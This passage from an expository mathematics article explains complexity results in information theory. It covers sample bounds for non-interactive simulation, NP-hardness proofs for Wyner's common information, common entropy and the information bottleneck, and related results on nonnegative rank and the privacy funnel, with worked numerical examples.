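where α is the smallest positive probability in the source. The proof fixes a bounded number of the samples so that each remaining one has little influence on the outputs. Alice and Bob then do about as well with correlated Gaussians, and a theorem of Borell says that the best two-outcome strategy for those is a simple threshold.

For three or more outcomes, no counterpart of Borell's theorem was available, and the probability of agreement and the two marginals no longer determine the joint distribution. *Non interactive simulation of correlated distributions is decidable* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2017) nonetheless proved decidability for every finite target. Its bound on the number of samples is computable but has Ackermann-type growth, which is eventually faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Dimension Reduction for Polynomials over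 Gaussian Space and Applications* (Ghazi, Kamath and Raghavendra, 2017) reduced the number of samples to a single exponential. The running time is still triply exponential because the algorithm tries every strategy. A strategy assigns an output to each possible value of the samples, and exponentially many samples have doubly exponentially many possible values.

These bounds are too large to be useful in practice. The noisy table has 1/(1 − ρ) ≈ 500, and exp exp 500 has more than 10²¹⁶ digits. But they are only upper bounds, and later work has lowered the number of samples considerably. *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Distributed Sources with Finite Alphabets* (Salehi and Shirani, 2024) constructs explicit strategies for the case where source and target are both binary and the source's two bits are fair. It shows that the number of samples needed then grows only like log(1/ε), where ε now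 stands for the allowed error.

*Polynomial Sample Complexity of Noninteractive Simulation over Finite Alphabets* (Wang, November 2026) gives the most general improvement. It proves that for each fixed source, a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε and in the numbers of outcomes is enough. The exponent depends on the source, and is below 19 for one biased binary source with binary outputs. The constants may grow without bound as ρ approaches 1, and ρ is close to 1 when a common part has a little noise. At exactly ρ = 1, though, a logarithmic number of samples is enough, because Alice and Bob can use the common part as shared randomness. The theorem bounds the number of samples but not the running time, and trying every strategy on polynomially many samples would still take time doubly exponential in 1/ε.

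## Why is Wyner's common information NP-hard?

Wyner's J changes little under noise, but computing it still requires choosing among mediators that keep different information. Bruno and Vaccaro show that for some tables the best choice depends on whether the positive entries contain a large enough rectangle. Finding large rectangles is NP-hard, so computing J is NP-hard too. Their proof for the common entropy G uses the same idea but needs a different table.

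### A mediator cuts the table into rectangles

For each value w of a mediator W, collect the part of the table that belongs to it:

F_w(x,y) = P(x,y,w) = P(w) · P(x | w) · P(y | w).

Every entry of F_w is a number for the row times a number for the column, so F_w has rank one. The pieces F_w have no negative entries, and they add up to the table. Conversely, any way of writing the table as a sum of nonnegative rank-one pieces F_w defines a mediator, in which W takes the value w with probability F_w(x,y)/P(x,y) when the pair (x,y) occurs. Choosing a mediator is therefore the same as splitting the table into such pieces. For example, splitting it into rows gives W = X, and splitting it into columns gives W = Y.

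An entry of a piece is positive exactly when its row number and column number are both positive. The positive entries therefore form a rectangle: all the cells where some set of rows meets some set of columns (the rows and columns need not be adjacent). No entry of a piece can exceed the table's entry in the same cell, so the rectangle cannot contain a zero of the table. In the small table from the introduction, each row has three positive entries, and the largest rectangle without zeros is the 2 × 2 block where x₁ and x₂ meet y₁ and y₂.

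One way to cut that table into three pieces is to take half the mass of the 2 × 2 block as the first piece and what remains of the rows as the other two.

| Value of W | Cells | Entries | Mass | Entropy within the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x₁ and x₂ with y₁ and y₂ | 1/12 in all four | 1/3 | 2 bits |
| b | x₁ with y₁, y₂, y₃ | 1/12, 1/12, 1/6 | 1/3 | 1.5 bits |
| c | x₂ with y₁, y₂, y₄ | 1/12, 1/12, 1/6 | 1/3 | 1.5 bits |

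The quantity that J minimises is I(X,Y;W) = H(X,Y) − H(X,Y | W). The table fixes H(X,Y), so a good mediator is one whose pieces have high entropy on average. In this case the average is 5/3 bits, and

I(X,Y;W) = log₂6 − 5/3 = log₂3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

That is less than the 1 bit from choosing W = X, and it is exactly J, by the closed formula for an erased fair bit.

A distribution on s cells has an entropy of at most log₂ s. If no rectangle in the table has more than s cells, then no piece of any mediator has more than log₂ s bits of entropy, and so

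J ≥ H(X,Y) − log₂ s.

For the small table, s = 4 and the bound is log₂6 − 2 ≈ 0.585 bits. The true value is higher because the cells at y₃ and y₄ lie outside the 2 × 2 block, so other pieces have to cover them.

### From a search for rectangles to a probability table

The proof uses a hard problem called Maximum Edge Biclique. The input is a matrix of zeros and ones and a number k, and the question is whether the matrix contains a rectangle of at least k ones. Suppose the rows are people, the columns are films, and a 1 means that the person has seen the film. The task is to find a group of people and a list of films such that everyone in the group has seen every film on the list, and the size of the group times the length of the list is at least k. Peeters proved in 2003 that this problem is NP-complete.

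Bruno and Vaccaro first put the matrix into a regular form. If k is larger than the total number of ones, the matrix has no rectangle of at least k ones. If some row or column has k ones, it does. Otherwise every row has at most d = k − 1 ones, and they add columns until each row has exactly d. Each added column has a single 1, so a rectangle that uses it lies in one row and has at most d ones. They then add rows of d ones, each with its own new columns, until the number of rows n is a power of two. These additions create no rectangle of k or more ones, so the new matrix A has such a rectangle exactly when the original matrix does.

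This procedure produces the small table when we start with a 2 × 2 matrix of ones and ask for a rectangle of four ones. Then d = 3, each row needs one extra column, and the result has the rows 1110 and 1101.

To turn A into a probability table, divide it by its number of ones, N = nd. Each positive entry is 1/N and each row has mass 1/n, so

H(X) = log₂ n and H(X,Y) = log₂ N = log₂ n + log₂ d.

The mediator W = X cuts the table into its rows and uses log₂ n bits, so J ≤ log₂ n. If A has no rectangle with more than d ones, the lower bound applies with s = d and gives J ≥ log₂ n + log₂ d − log₂ d = log₂ n. Cutting the table into its rows is then optimal, and J = log₂ n.

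### What a larger rectangle gains

If A does have a larger rectangle, with σ > d cells, we can take a fraction t of the mass of each of its cells as one piece and leave the rest of the table cut into rows. This piece has mass tσ/N and is uniform on σ cells, so its entropy is log₂ σ. The same mass was previously in rows, each with entropy log₂ d. To first order in t, the average entropy of the pieces therefore rises by (tσ/N) · log₂(σ/d).

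There is also a loss, because the remaining rows are no longer uniform. But a uniform distribution has the most entropy possible, so a small change to it costs only an amount of order t². The precise bound is

I(X,Y;W) ≤ log₂ n − (tσ/N) · (log₂(σ/d) − t log₂ e),

where e ≈ 2.718. For small enough t the gain exceeds the loss. This is why the proof takes only a fraction of the rectangle. Bruno and Vaccaro set t = 1/(2(d+1)), which always brings J below log₂ n − 1/(4N²).

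The small table shows how the result depends on t.

| Fraction t of the 2 × 2 block | I(X,Y;W) | H(W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (W = X) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 (the proof's choice) | 0.968 | 1.330 |
| 1/2 | 0.918 | 1.585 |
| 1 | 1.252 | 1.252 |

With N = 6, the proof guarantees a gain of only 1/144 ≈ 0.007 bits, while the value of t used in the proof gains 0.032 bits and the best value gains 0.082 bits. Taking the whole block is worse than taking none of it, because the leftover pieces are then single cells, which have no entropy.

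So J either equals log₂ n or lies below log₂ n − 1/(4N²), depending on whether the original matrix has a rectangle of at least k ones. We can tell the two cases apart by checking whether J ≤ θ, where θ = log₂ n − 1/(8N²) is halfway across this gap. Because n is a power of two, log₂ n is a whole number and θ is rational, as the problem requires. If the original matrix has m ones, the table has fewer than 4m³ entries, so writing it down takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for J would therefore give one for Maximum Edge Biclique.

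Every entry of the table is 0 or 1/N, so the hardness comes from the pattern of zeros. The reduction from the partition problem in the previous section instead relies on probabilities with many digits.

### Why common entropy needs another table

The last column of the table above shows why the same proof fails for G. The best mediator for J has an entropy of 1.585 bits, because G also counts the randomness that decides whether a cell of the block goes to the block piece or to its row.

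No other mediator does better than W = X for G. Any piece that covers the cell at y₃ lies entirely in row x₁, because y₃ is zero in the other row. Likewise, any piece that covers y₄ lies entirely in x₂. The remaining pieces may span both rows, but then they can use only y₁ and y₂. Let c₁ and c₂ be the masses that these spanning pieces take from the two rows, each at most 1/3. Merging pieces never raises the entropy of their masses, so H(W) is at least the entropy of the three masses

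1/2 − c₁, 1/2 − c₂ and c₁ + c₂.

This entropy is a concave function of c₁ and c₂, so its minimum lies at a corner of the allowed square. It is 1 bit when both are 0, about 1.46 bits when one is 1/3 and the other is 0, and about 1.25 bits when both are 1/3, so G = 1. This equals log₂ n, the value G would also have if no rectangle had more than d cells. Computing G for this table therefore can't reveal that it does contain such a rectangle.

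H(W) depends only on the masses of the pieces, so a spanning piece lowers it only if the piece is heavy. Bruno and Vaccaro calculate that extracting a piece of mass μ from n rows of mass 1/n gives

H(W) ≤ log₂ n + μ log₂(e/(nμ)).

This is below log₂ n if the piece has more than e times the mass of a row. In the small table, the whole block has mass 2/3 and a row has mass 1/2, so the ratio is only 4/3.

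The second construction makes large rectangles heavier by replacing each row of A with T identical copies, where T is the smallest power of two that is at least 16(d+1). A rectangle of d+1 cells in A then becomes one of T(d+1) cells, while a row still has only d. Copying alone would not work, because the T copies of a single row also form a rectangle, which is T times as heavy as a row. Extracting it would lower the entropy even when A has no large rectangle.

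To prevent this, each copy gets a private column with one heavy entry in that copy's row. Only pieces inside the row can cover this entry, because the rest of the column is zero. If an ordinary cell has weight 1, the private entry has an integer weight λ slightly above Td/e, and each row weighs d + λ. With this λ, a spanning piece of Td cells is not quite heavy enough to be worth extracting, but a spanning piece of T(d+1) cells is heavy enough.

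For the small table's pattern, T = 64 and λ = 71. The new table has 128 rows and 132 columns. Each row weighs 74 units, so the limit is e × 74 ≈ 201. The copies of the 2 × 2 block form a rectangle of 256 cells, which exceeds the limit, whereas the copies of a single row have only 192 ordinary cells. Setting W = X gives log₂128 = 7 bits, and extracting the large rectangle as a single piece lowers this to about 6.990 bits.

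The remaining step is to show that W = X is optimal when A has no large rectangle. Let M be the total weight of the table, and suppose that spanning pieces take a total mass τ out of the rows. The rest of each row still contains the row's private entry, so it has mass at least λ/M. Bruno and Vaccaro use this to show that the change in the rows' contribution to H(W) is at least τ log₂(eλ/M), which is negative. Each spanning piece has at most Td ordinary cells and a mass of at most Td/M, so together these pieces contribute at least τ log₂(M/(Td)). The total change in H(W) is therefore at least τ log₂(eλ/(Td)), which is nonnegative because λ ≥ Td/e.

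So G is either log₂(nT) or less than log₂(nT) − 1/N, where N is the number of positive entries. In the example, N = 512 and the actual drop is 0.010 bits, about five times the guaranteed drop of 1/512.

### How large an error do the proofs exclude?

An algorithm that estimates J or G to within half the gap could distinguish the two cases. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the following additive errors on every table, where N is the number of positive entries and L is the total number of entries.

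| | All tables | Strictly positive tables |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1/(8N²) | 1/(16L²) |
| G | 1/(2N) | 8/L |

The second column addresses the objection that real tables may have no exact zeros. Bruno and Vaccaro fill the zeros of their tables with a total mass of 2⁻¹⁶L⁻⁹ and prove that J and G then change by at most 1/(16L²), which is too little to close the gap. One direction of the proof is simple, because any mediator for the old table becomes one for the new table if we shrink its pieces slightly and add the filled cells row by row.

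The other direction is harder, because a piece of the new table may spread across cells that used to be zero. If a fraction δ of a piece lies on such cells, we can trim it to a smaller rectangle that avoids them. This removes at most a fraction 2√(aδ) of the piece, where a is the smaller of the numbers of rows and columns. The trimmed mass goes back into the rows, and there is so little of it that the objective value hardly changes.

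The filled entries are extremely small. In the small table, each zero becomes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The result shows that exact zeros are unnecessary for hardness, and it leaves open the case from the introduction in which all entries are of similar size. (The error of 8/L for G may look larger than 1/(2N), but these tables have at least 32 times as many entries as the unfilled table had positive ones, so it is smaller.)

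These errors are very small. For a table with a thousand positive entries, the bounds are about 10⁻⁷ bits for J and 0.0005 bits for G. A fast algorithm with a guaranteed error of 0.001 bits on every table would contradict neither theorem, because the bound for G exceeds 0.001 bits only for tables with fewer than 500 positive entries, and NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with the size of the table. The error that Bruno and Vaccaro rule out for the information bottleneck also shrinks, slightly faster than one over the number of rows.

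For J, the same tables give a stronger bound if we take several independent copies. J adds up over independent pairs, so k copies of a hard table have a J of either k log₂ n or less than k log₂ n − k/(4N²). The combined table has N′ = Nᵏ positive entries, and for a fixed k it takes only polynomial time to write down. In terms of its own size, the excluded error is

k / (8N′^(2/k)).

With two copies this is 1/(4N′), and with twenty it is 2.5/N′^0.1. By choosing k large enough, we can exclude any error that shrinks as a fixed power of the table's size, however small the power. We can't exclude a constant error this way, because that would take on the order of N² copies and a table with exponentially many entries. The argument also doesn't carry over to G, because G for k copies can be less than k times G for one copy.

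The main question Bruno and Vaccaro leave open is whether approximating J or G to within some fixed error, say 0.01 bits, is already NP-hard. They consider it equally important to find efficient algorithms with explicit error guarantees. ECCC, an online archive for complexity theory, listed their paper on 24 November 2026, and nobody seems to have published an improvement by early December. For most practical purposes, the hardness of approximation matters more than the hardness of computing the exact value, since an error of 0.01 bits would make a difference in few applications.

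### Counting the pieces instead of weighing them

A simpler way to measure a decomposition is to count its pieces. The nonnegative rank of a table, rank₊, is the smallest number of nonnegative rank-one pieces that add up to it, or in other words the smallest number of values that a mediator can have. Since a variable with r values has an entropy of at most log₂ r,

J ≤ G ≤ log₂ rank₊.

For the small table, the three numbers are 0.918, 1 and 1. Using the fewest pieces does not always give the best J. A mediator with only two values needs one piece for the cell at y₃ and another for the cell at y₄, so each piece lies in a single row and the mediator is just X. A mediator needs at least three values to get below 1 bit.

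Researchers knew much earlier that the nonnegative rank is hard to compute. The standard reference, *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007), studies whether a matrix of ordinary rank k can be split into exactly k nonnegative pieces. Vavasis turns this into a geometry problem. For k = 3, the input becomes a polygon with some points inside it, and the problem is to decide whether some triangle inside the polygon contains all the points.

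Exactly two triangles inside the unit square contain the four points (0, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 3/4). One has the left side of the square as an edge and its third corner at the midpoint of the right side, and the other is its mirror image. Vavasis uses a higher-dimensional version of this two-way choice to represent each true-or-false variable of a logical formula, and adds constraints so that a solution exists exactly when the formula can be true.

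A shorter proof, in Shitov (2016), *The nonnegative rank of a matrix*, looks more like the argument for J. It starts from the problem of covering a network with as few cliques as possible. Make a matrix with a row and a column for every member of the network. Put 1s on the diagonal, a 0 wherever two members are not connected, and a free entry between 0 and 1 wherever they are. If a rank-one piece is positive at the diagonal cells of both u and v, it is also positive where row u meets column v, so u and v must be connected. The members whose diagonal cells are positive in a given piece therefore form a clique, and the fewest pieces correspond to the fewest cliques. A further construction replaces each free entry with fixed entries, adding exactly four pieces. Shitov notes that Jiang and Ravikumar had essentially published this proof in 1993, in different terms.

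These results don't imply that J or G is hard to compute, because log₂ rank₊ can be far above both. Suppose a table's only positive entries are 1,001 on the diagonal, where one is 0.999 and the other thousand split the remaining 0.001 equally. Each diagonal cell needs its own piece, so log₂ rank₊ is almost 10 bits. But J and G are both about 0.021 bits, because a thousand of those pieces have a total mass of only 0.001.

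The difference disappears if we take many copies and allow a small change to the table. In the diagonal example, n copies have 1,001ⁿ diagonal entries, but nearly all the mass is on roughly 2^(0.021n) of them, and deleting the others barely changes the distribution. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* gives a theorem that, for every table, J is the limit of log₂ rank₊ per copy when the many-copy table may change slightly. This link is useful in optimisation, where the nonnegative rank of a certain matrix determines how many inequalities a linear program needs to describe a given set of solutions. *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (Braun, Jain and colleagues, 2016) studies J as a lower bound on log₂ rank₊, so a large J shows that any such program must be large.

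The exact difficulty of computing the nonnegative rank is also known. Vavasis proves only that the problem is NP-hard, although several well-known references cite his paper for NP-completeness. To be in NP, the problem would need a short proof whenever a factorisation exists. Writing down the factors does not always work, because they may need irrational entries. Shitov gives a 21 × 21 matrix of whole numbers that is a sum of 19 nonnegative rank-one matrices, but not of 19 with rational entries.

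In *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016), Shitov shows that the nonnegative rank problem is exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP and may be harder. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of equally hard problems, includes the nonnegative rank. Bruno and Vaccaro give no matching upper bound for J and G. Deciding whether J ≤ θ also involves logarithms, which polynomial equations cannot express directly.

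Small ranks are easier. For any fixed number of pieces, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an exact factorisation exists, and with two pieces this takes only linear time. But a table estimated from samples rarely has exactly low rank, so we would look instead for the sum of two pieces closest to it. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the sum with the smallest squared error is NP-hard, even when all the table's entries are small whole numbers. Colbrook had already posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness on 11 September 2026. Allowing approximation makes an easy problem hard here, as it does when merging states.

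## Why is the information bottleneck NP-hard?

Bruno and Vaccaro proved in October 2026 that the information bottleneck is NP-hard, even though it looks easier than Wyner's J because its summary T depends on X alone and doesn't have to make anything independent. The proof hides a clique, a group of vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another, instead of the large rectangle they hid in the table for J.

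### A budget or a price

The constrained form of the problem, IB(R), asks for the largest I(Y;T) with I(X;T) ≤ R. The Lagrangian form replaces the budget R with a price β for each bit kept about X:

L_β = max [I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)], over all summaries T of X.

IB(R) and L_β are related through the points (I(X;T), I(Y;T)) for all possible summaries T. These points fill a convex region, because we can toss a biased coin to choose between two summaries and record the outcome in T, which gives any point on the segment between them. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) explains that IB(R) is the upper boundary of this region. A line of slope β that touches the boundary from above meets the vertical axis at height L_β.

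The problem is nontrivial only when β is strictly between 0 and 1. For β ≥ 1, the maximum is always zero. T depends on Y only through X, so I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T), and the objective is at most (1 − β) I(X;T) ≤ 0. A constant T achieves zero. At β = 0, the objective does not penalize information about X, so T = X is optimal.

### Why non-convexity was not a proof

Researchers knew long before 2026 that the bottleneck is a non-convex problem. It maximizes I(Y;T), which is a convex function of the encoder's probabilities P(t | x), and a convex function can have many local maxima on a convex set. The standard iterative algorithms guarantee only a local optimum. Asoodeh and Calmon proved that T needs no more values than X, but this still leaves a search over |X|(|X| − 1) numbers.

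Non-convexity and local optima do not show that the problem is hard. The maximal correlation ρ is also the solution of a non-convex problem, but a singular value decomposition finds it quickly. Even if one algorithm gets stuck at a local optimum, another may avoid it.

Take the problem of maximising a quadratic form Σ A(u,v) p(u) p(v). If the squares of the numbers p(v) must sum to 1, the maximum is the largest eigenvalue of A, which is easy to compute. If the p(v) must instead be nonnegative and sum to 1, the problem is NP-hard, as *Self-concordance is NP-hard* (2013) points out. The reason is a theorem that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965. Draw two vertices of a graph independently from the same distribution p. The largest possible probability that an edge joins them is

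max Σ p(u) p(v) = 1 − 1/ω,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of connected vertices and ω is the size of the largest clique.

If u and v are not connected, no term contains both p(u) and p(v), so the sum changes linearly as we shift probability from one to the other. We can therefore move all of their probability to one of them without lowering the sum. We repeat this until every two vertices that still have probability are connected, so that they form a clique of size j ≤ ω. Within a clique, the two draws are unconnected only when they are the same vertex, which has probability at least 1/j.

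So a maximum over continuous probabilities can encode the search for a clique. The bottleneck turns out to encode it too.

### From a graph to a table

The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph G contains a clique of size k (a k-clique). We can assume that k ≥ 4, because for smaller k we can quickly check every group of k vertices. We can also assume that G has at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, since a k-clique needs that many.

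Two graphs with six edges each serve as examples for k = 4. The first, K₄, has four vertices and every possible edge, so it is a 4-clique. The second is a ring of six vertices, which contains no 4-clique.

Bruno and Vaccaro enlarge G by building a clique of k − 1 vertices around each edge. For each edge, they add k − 3 new vertices and connect them to each other and to both ends of the edge. For k = 4, this adds one vertex per edge and turns each edge into a triangle. The added cliques may share vertices but never edges, so every edge of the enlarged graph lies in exactly one of them. A new vertex has no neighbours outside its added clique, so the construction creates no new clique of size k. Both enlarged examples have six added triangles and 18 edges.

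X is a uniformly random edge of the enlarged graph together with a direction, which gives 36 values in the examples. Y is one of the two endpoints of that edge, chosen by a fair coin. (The direction has no effect on Y, and merging equal rows would remove it. It only makes the formulas simpler.)

The obvious summary, T₀, is the added clique that contains the edge. In both examples, T₀ is equally likely to be any of the six added triangles, so I(X;T₀) = log₂6 ≈ 2.585. Given the triangle, Y is equally likely to be any of three vertices, so H(Y | T₀) = log₂3 ≈ 1.585. The examples differ only in H(Y), which is 3.113 for K₄ and 3.503 for the ring. At β = 1/2, the objective I(Y;T₀) − βI(X;T₀) is therefore 1.528 − 1.292 = 0.236 bits for K₄ and 1.918 − 1.292 = 0.626 bits for the ring. The proof shows that T₀ is optimal at this β exactly when G has no k-clique.

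### What makes a summary good

When T takes the value t, it leaves some distribution Q over the directed edges, and Q in turn gives a distribution π over the vertices that Y may be. Define the cost of Q as

g(Q) = H(π) − ½ H(Q).

Writing both mutual informations as differences of entropies gives

I(Y;T) − ½ I(X;T) = g(P_X) − the average of g(Q) over the values of T,

where P_X is the distribution of X before anyone sees T. The table fixes g(P_X), so the best summary is the one with the lowest average cost. A low cost means that Q leaves the edge very uncertain and the vertex fairly certain. Q should therefore cover many edges on few vertices, and nothing packs edges more densely than a clique. If Q is uniform over the directed edges of a clique with j vertices, then H(π) = log₂ j and H(Q) = log₂ j(j − 1), so its cost is

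c_j = −½ log₂(1 − 1/j).

This falls as j grows: c₃ ≈ 0.292 and c₄ ≈ 0.208. Every value of T₀ has cost c_{k−1}.

### The key inequality

It remains to show that no cleverly chosen Q costs less than a clique does. For every distribution Q on the directed edges of a graph whose largest clique has ω vertices,

g(Q) ≥ c_ω, or equivalently H(Q) ≤ 2H(π) + log₂(1 − 1/ω).

The proof compares Q with the distribution in which both ends of the edge are independent draws from π. The relative entropy between them is

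D = Σ Q(u,v) log₂ [Q(u,v) / (π(u)π(v))].

Since π is the average of the distributions of the two ends, D equals 2H(π) − H(Q), which is 2g(Q). Jensen's inequality says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and this gives

D ≥ −log₂ Σ π(u) π(v),

with the sum over connected ordered pairs. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the sum is at most 1 − 1/ω. So 2g(Q) ≥ −log₂(1 − 1/ω) = 2c_ω.

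In the enlarged ring, let Q be uniform over all 36 directed edges. Then π gives 1/9 to each old vertex and 1/18 to each new one, and g(Q) ≈ 0.918. Two independent draws from π are connected with probability 8/27, so g(Q) is at least 0.877 by Jensen's inequality. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, this probability is at most 2/3 for any π, and using 2/3 in place of 8/27 weakens the lower bound to c₃ ≈ 0.292. If Q is instead uniform on a single triangle, g(Q) and both lower bounds equal c₃.

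Chao and Yu (2024), in *When Entropy Meets Turán*, had already proved this inequality for distributions that give both directions of an edge the same probability. The general case follows from theirs, because averaging Q with its reversal leaves π unchanged and can only raise H(Q). They were looking for an entropy proof of Turán's theorem, which limits the number of edges in a graph without large cliques. To get Turán's bound, take Q uniform over all the directed edges of a graph with n vertices and E edges. Then H(Q) = log₂ 2E and H(π) ≤ log₂ n, so

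2E ≤ (1 − 1/ω) n².

*A survey on graphs with convex quadratic stability number* (2018) shows that the same bound follows directly from the Motzkin–Straus theorem when every vertex has equal weight. According to *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026), the entropy version of Turán's theorem has since led to new results for hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. Bruno and Vaccaro disclose that ChatGPT drew their attention to both this version and the Motzkin–Straus theorem.

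If G has no k-clique, the largest clique in the enlarged graph has k − 1 vertices. No value of any summary then scores below c_{k−1}, so T₀ is optimal and L_{1/2} = g(P_X) − c_{k−1}. For the ring, L_{1/2} is 0.626 bits.

### What a k-clique gains

Suppose now that G contains a k-clique. The uniform distribution on the clique's edges has the lower cost c_k, and the randomised summary T₁ makes use of it. T₁ works like T₀, except that when X is an edge of the k-clique, T₁ outputs a special symbol ⋆ with probability p. Given ⋆, X is equally likely to be any directed edge of the k-clique.

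This has a price. The edges that go to ⋆ are missing from the added cliques they came from, so the distributions there are no longer uniform and cost more. As with the rectangles in the proof for J, the gain is proportional to p and the loss to p² when p is small, so a small enough p always gives an improvement. For K₄ the values are:

| p | I(X;T) | I(Y;T) | I(Y;T) − ½ I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
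| 0 (T₀) | 2.585 | 1.528 | 0.2358 |
| 1/36 (the proof's choice) | 2.576 | 1.525 | 0.2366 |
| 1/4 | 2.513 | 1.496 | 0.2400 |
| 1 | 2.642 | 1.447 | 0.1258 |

At p = 1/4, T₁ keeps 0.072 bits less about X than T₀ and 0.032 bits less about Y. Since each bit saved about X counts as half a bit about Y, T₁ has a net gain of 0.004 bits. At p = 1, each added triangle loses its original edge, leaving the two edges at its new vertex, which have a cost of 0.5.

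In general, Bruno and Vaccaro set p = 1/(4(k − 1)²) and show that T₁ then beats T₀ by more than

δ = 1/(8N(k − 1)⁴),

where N is the number of edges in G. For K₄ this guarantees 0.00026 bits, and the actual gain is 0.00076. So L_{1/2} either equals g(P_X) − c_{k−1} or exceeds it by more than δ. The value of g(P_X) depends only on how many neighbours each vertex has, so the reduction can place a rational threshold inside the gap without knowing whether G has a k-clique.

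### Other prices, and a fixed budget

The price 1/2 matches the two endpoints of an edge, but a change to Y gives every other price. For β = 1/4, replace Y with a variable Z that shows Y half the time and is blank otherwise. Then I(Z;T) = ½ I(Y;T), and

I(Z;T) − ¼ I(X;T) = ½ [I(Y;T) − ½ I(X;T)].

For β = 3/4, let Z consist of either Y or X, each with probability ½, and a label indicating which. Then I(Z;T) = ½ I(Y;T) + ½ I(X;T), and subtracting ¾ I(X;T) gives the same right-hand side. Similar mixtures cover every rational β between 0 and 1, with the objective scaled by 2β or 2(1 − β), whichever is smaller. An approximation argument extends the result to every irrational β between 0 and 1 whose digits can be computed in polynomial time. The problem is therefore hard for essentially all non-trivial β, although the scaling means that the error ruled out by the result is small when β is near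 0 or 1.

In the earlier plot of I(Y;T) against I(X;T), every summary lies on or below the line of slope 1/2 through T₀ if G has no k-clique. If G has one, T₁ lies more than δ above that line. For the constrained form, the reduction therefore sets the budget R to I(X;T₁) and compares the optimum with the line's height at R. T₁ exists only if G has a k-clique, but the reduction can compute R without knowing whether it does, because the formula for I(X;T₁) contains only N and k. For K₄, R ≈ 2.576, where the line has height 1.5238 and T₁ has height 1.5245.

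### How large an error do the proofs exclude?

In terms of the number of rows |X|, the gap δ is of order 1/(|X| k²). Since k can grow with the graph, this gives an excluded error of order |X|^(−3/2) at first. Bruno and Vaccaro then improve it by padding G with a very large number of isolated edges. These create no clique of size k but add rows, until k² is smaller than any chosen small power of |X|. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then achieve the following errors on every table, for any fixed α > 0:

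| | Excluded additive error |
|---|---|
| L_{1/2} | 1/(36 \|X\|^(1+α)) |
| IB(R) | 1/(96 \|X\|^(1+α)) |

Padding can't bring the exponent down to exactly 1, because that would require a bound on k. For any fixed k, an algorithm can solve the clique problem in polynomial time by trying every group of k vertices. Bruno and Vaccaro therefore leave open the cases where the error is of order 1/|X| or constant.

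Independent copies, which strengthened the bound for J, also settle the question for 1/|X|. We need to show that L_β for two copies is twice L_β for one. Let T be any summary of the pair (X₁,X₂), and treat T as a summary of X₁ and (T,X₁) as a summary of X₂. Then I(X₁;T) + I(X₂;T,X₁) is exactly I(X₁,X₂;T). The corresponding sum for Y, I(Y₁;T) + I(Y₂;T,X₁), is at least I(Y₁,Y₂;T), because Y₁ is a noisy version of X₁ and so helps no more than X₁ does. The objective for T is therefore at most the sum of two single-copy objectives.

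Two copies of a hard table have |X|² rows and twice the gap. In terms of the number of rows in the new table, the excluded error for L_{1/2} is

1/(18 |X|^((1+α)/2)),

which is larger than 1/|X| for big tables. More copies rule out an error that shrinks as any fixed power of |X|, however small, and since IB(R) is concave in R, the same holds for the constrained form. As with J, constant errors remain open.

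### The privacy funnel

The privacy funnel reverses the aim of the bottleneck. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a user who wants to share data X with an analyst while hiding a related private fact Y. The user releases a distorted version T, chosen to solve

PF(r) = min I(Y;T), subject to I(X;T) ≥ r.

For example, X may be a photograph that the user wants software to classify, and Y the place where it was taken. Mutual information is a reasonable measure of the leak because it bounds how much a broad class of attacks can gain. If an analyst tries to infer Y and the loss from a wrong belief is at most L in absolute value, seeing T lowers the expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(Y;T), with information measured in nats.

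The funnel is the lower boundary of the same convex region in the plot of all summaries. For the small table from the introduction, the upper and lower boundaries coincide. Y is a copy of X that is erased with probability 2/3, so every summary leaks a third as much information about Y as it reveals about X (I(Y;T) = ⅓ I(X;T)). In general the boundaries differ, and the funnel needs its own proof. The constraint I(X;T) ≥ r makes the funnel problem non-convex, and the greedy algorithm that Makhdoumi and colleagues propose is not guaranteed to find the global optimum.

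Bruno and Vaccaro reuse the enlarged graph, the random directed edge X and the summaries T₀ and T₁, but change Y. They start from a lower limit on the leak:

I(Y;T) ≥ I(X;T) − H(X | Y).

It holds because, once Y is known, T can add at most H(X | Y) bits of information about X. A summary T reaches this limit exactly when T and Y together determine X.

Two directed edges are compatible if some clique contains all their endpoints. The new Y either determines X or narrows it down to two incompatible edges, each with probability 1/2. If T specifies a clique that contains X, then T and Y together determine X, because the clique can contain at most one edge of an incompatible pair, and so T reaches the limit. T₀ always reaches it, at a rate of I(X;T₀) = log₂ N.

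The question is whether any summary can reach the limit at a lower rate. Naming a larger clique reveals less about X, so a k-clique helps lower the rate. For the funnel, the proof sets p = 1/(2k), which lets T₁ reach the limit at a rate below log₂ N − 3/(4|X|). For K₄, T₁ has a rate of 2.546 bits, compared with 2.585 for T₀. Subtracting H(X | Y), which is 0.741 bits, from T₁'s rate gives a leak of 1.805 bits.

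Without a k-clique, every summary with a rate below log₂ N exceeds the limit by at least

(log₂ N − I(X;T)) / |X|.

The argument resembles the one for the Motzkin–Straus theorem. It starts from the entropy H(Q) and subtracts a penalty for each pair of incompatible edges that are both possible under Q. This penalized entropy is a convex function of the amount of probability shifted between two such edges, so we can move all of their probability to one of them without lowering the penalized entropy. Repeating this confines Q to a single clique, where its entropy is at most log₂ (k − 1)(k − 2). For the ring, the limit at a rate of 2.546 bits is 1.713 bits, and every summary with that rate leaks at least 0.001 bits more than the limit.

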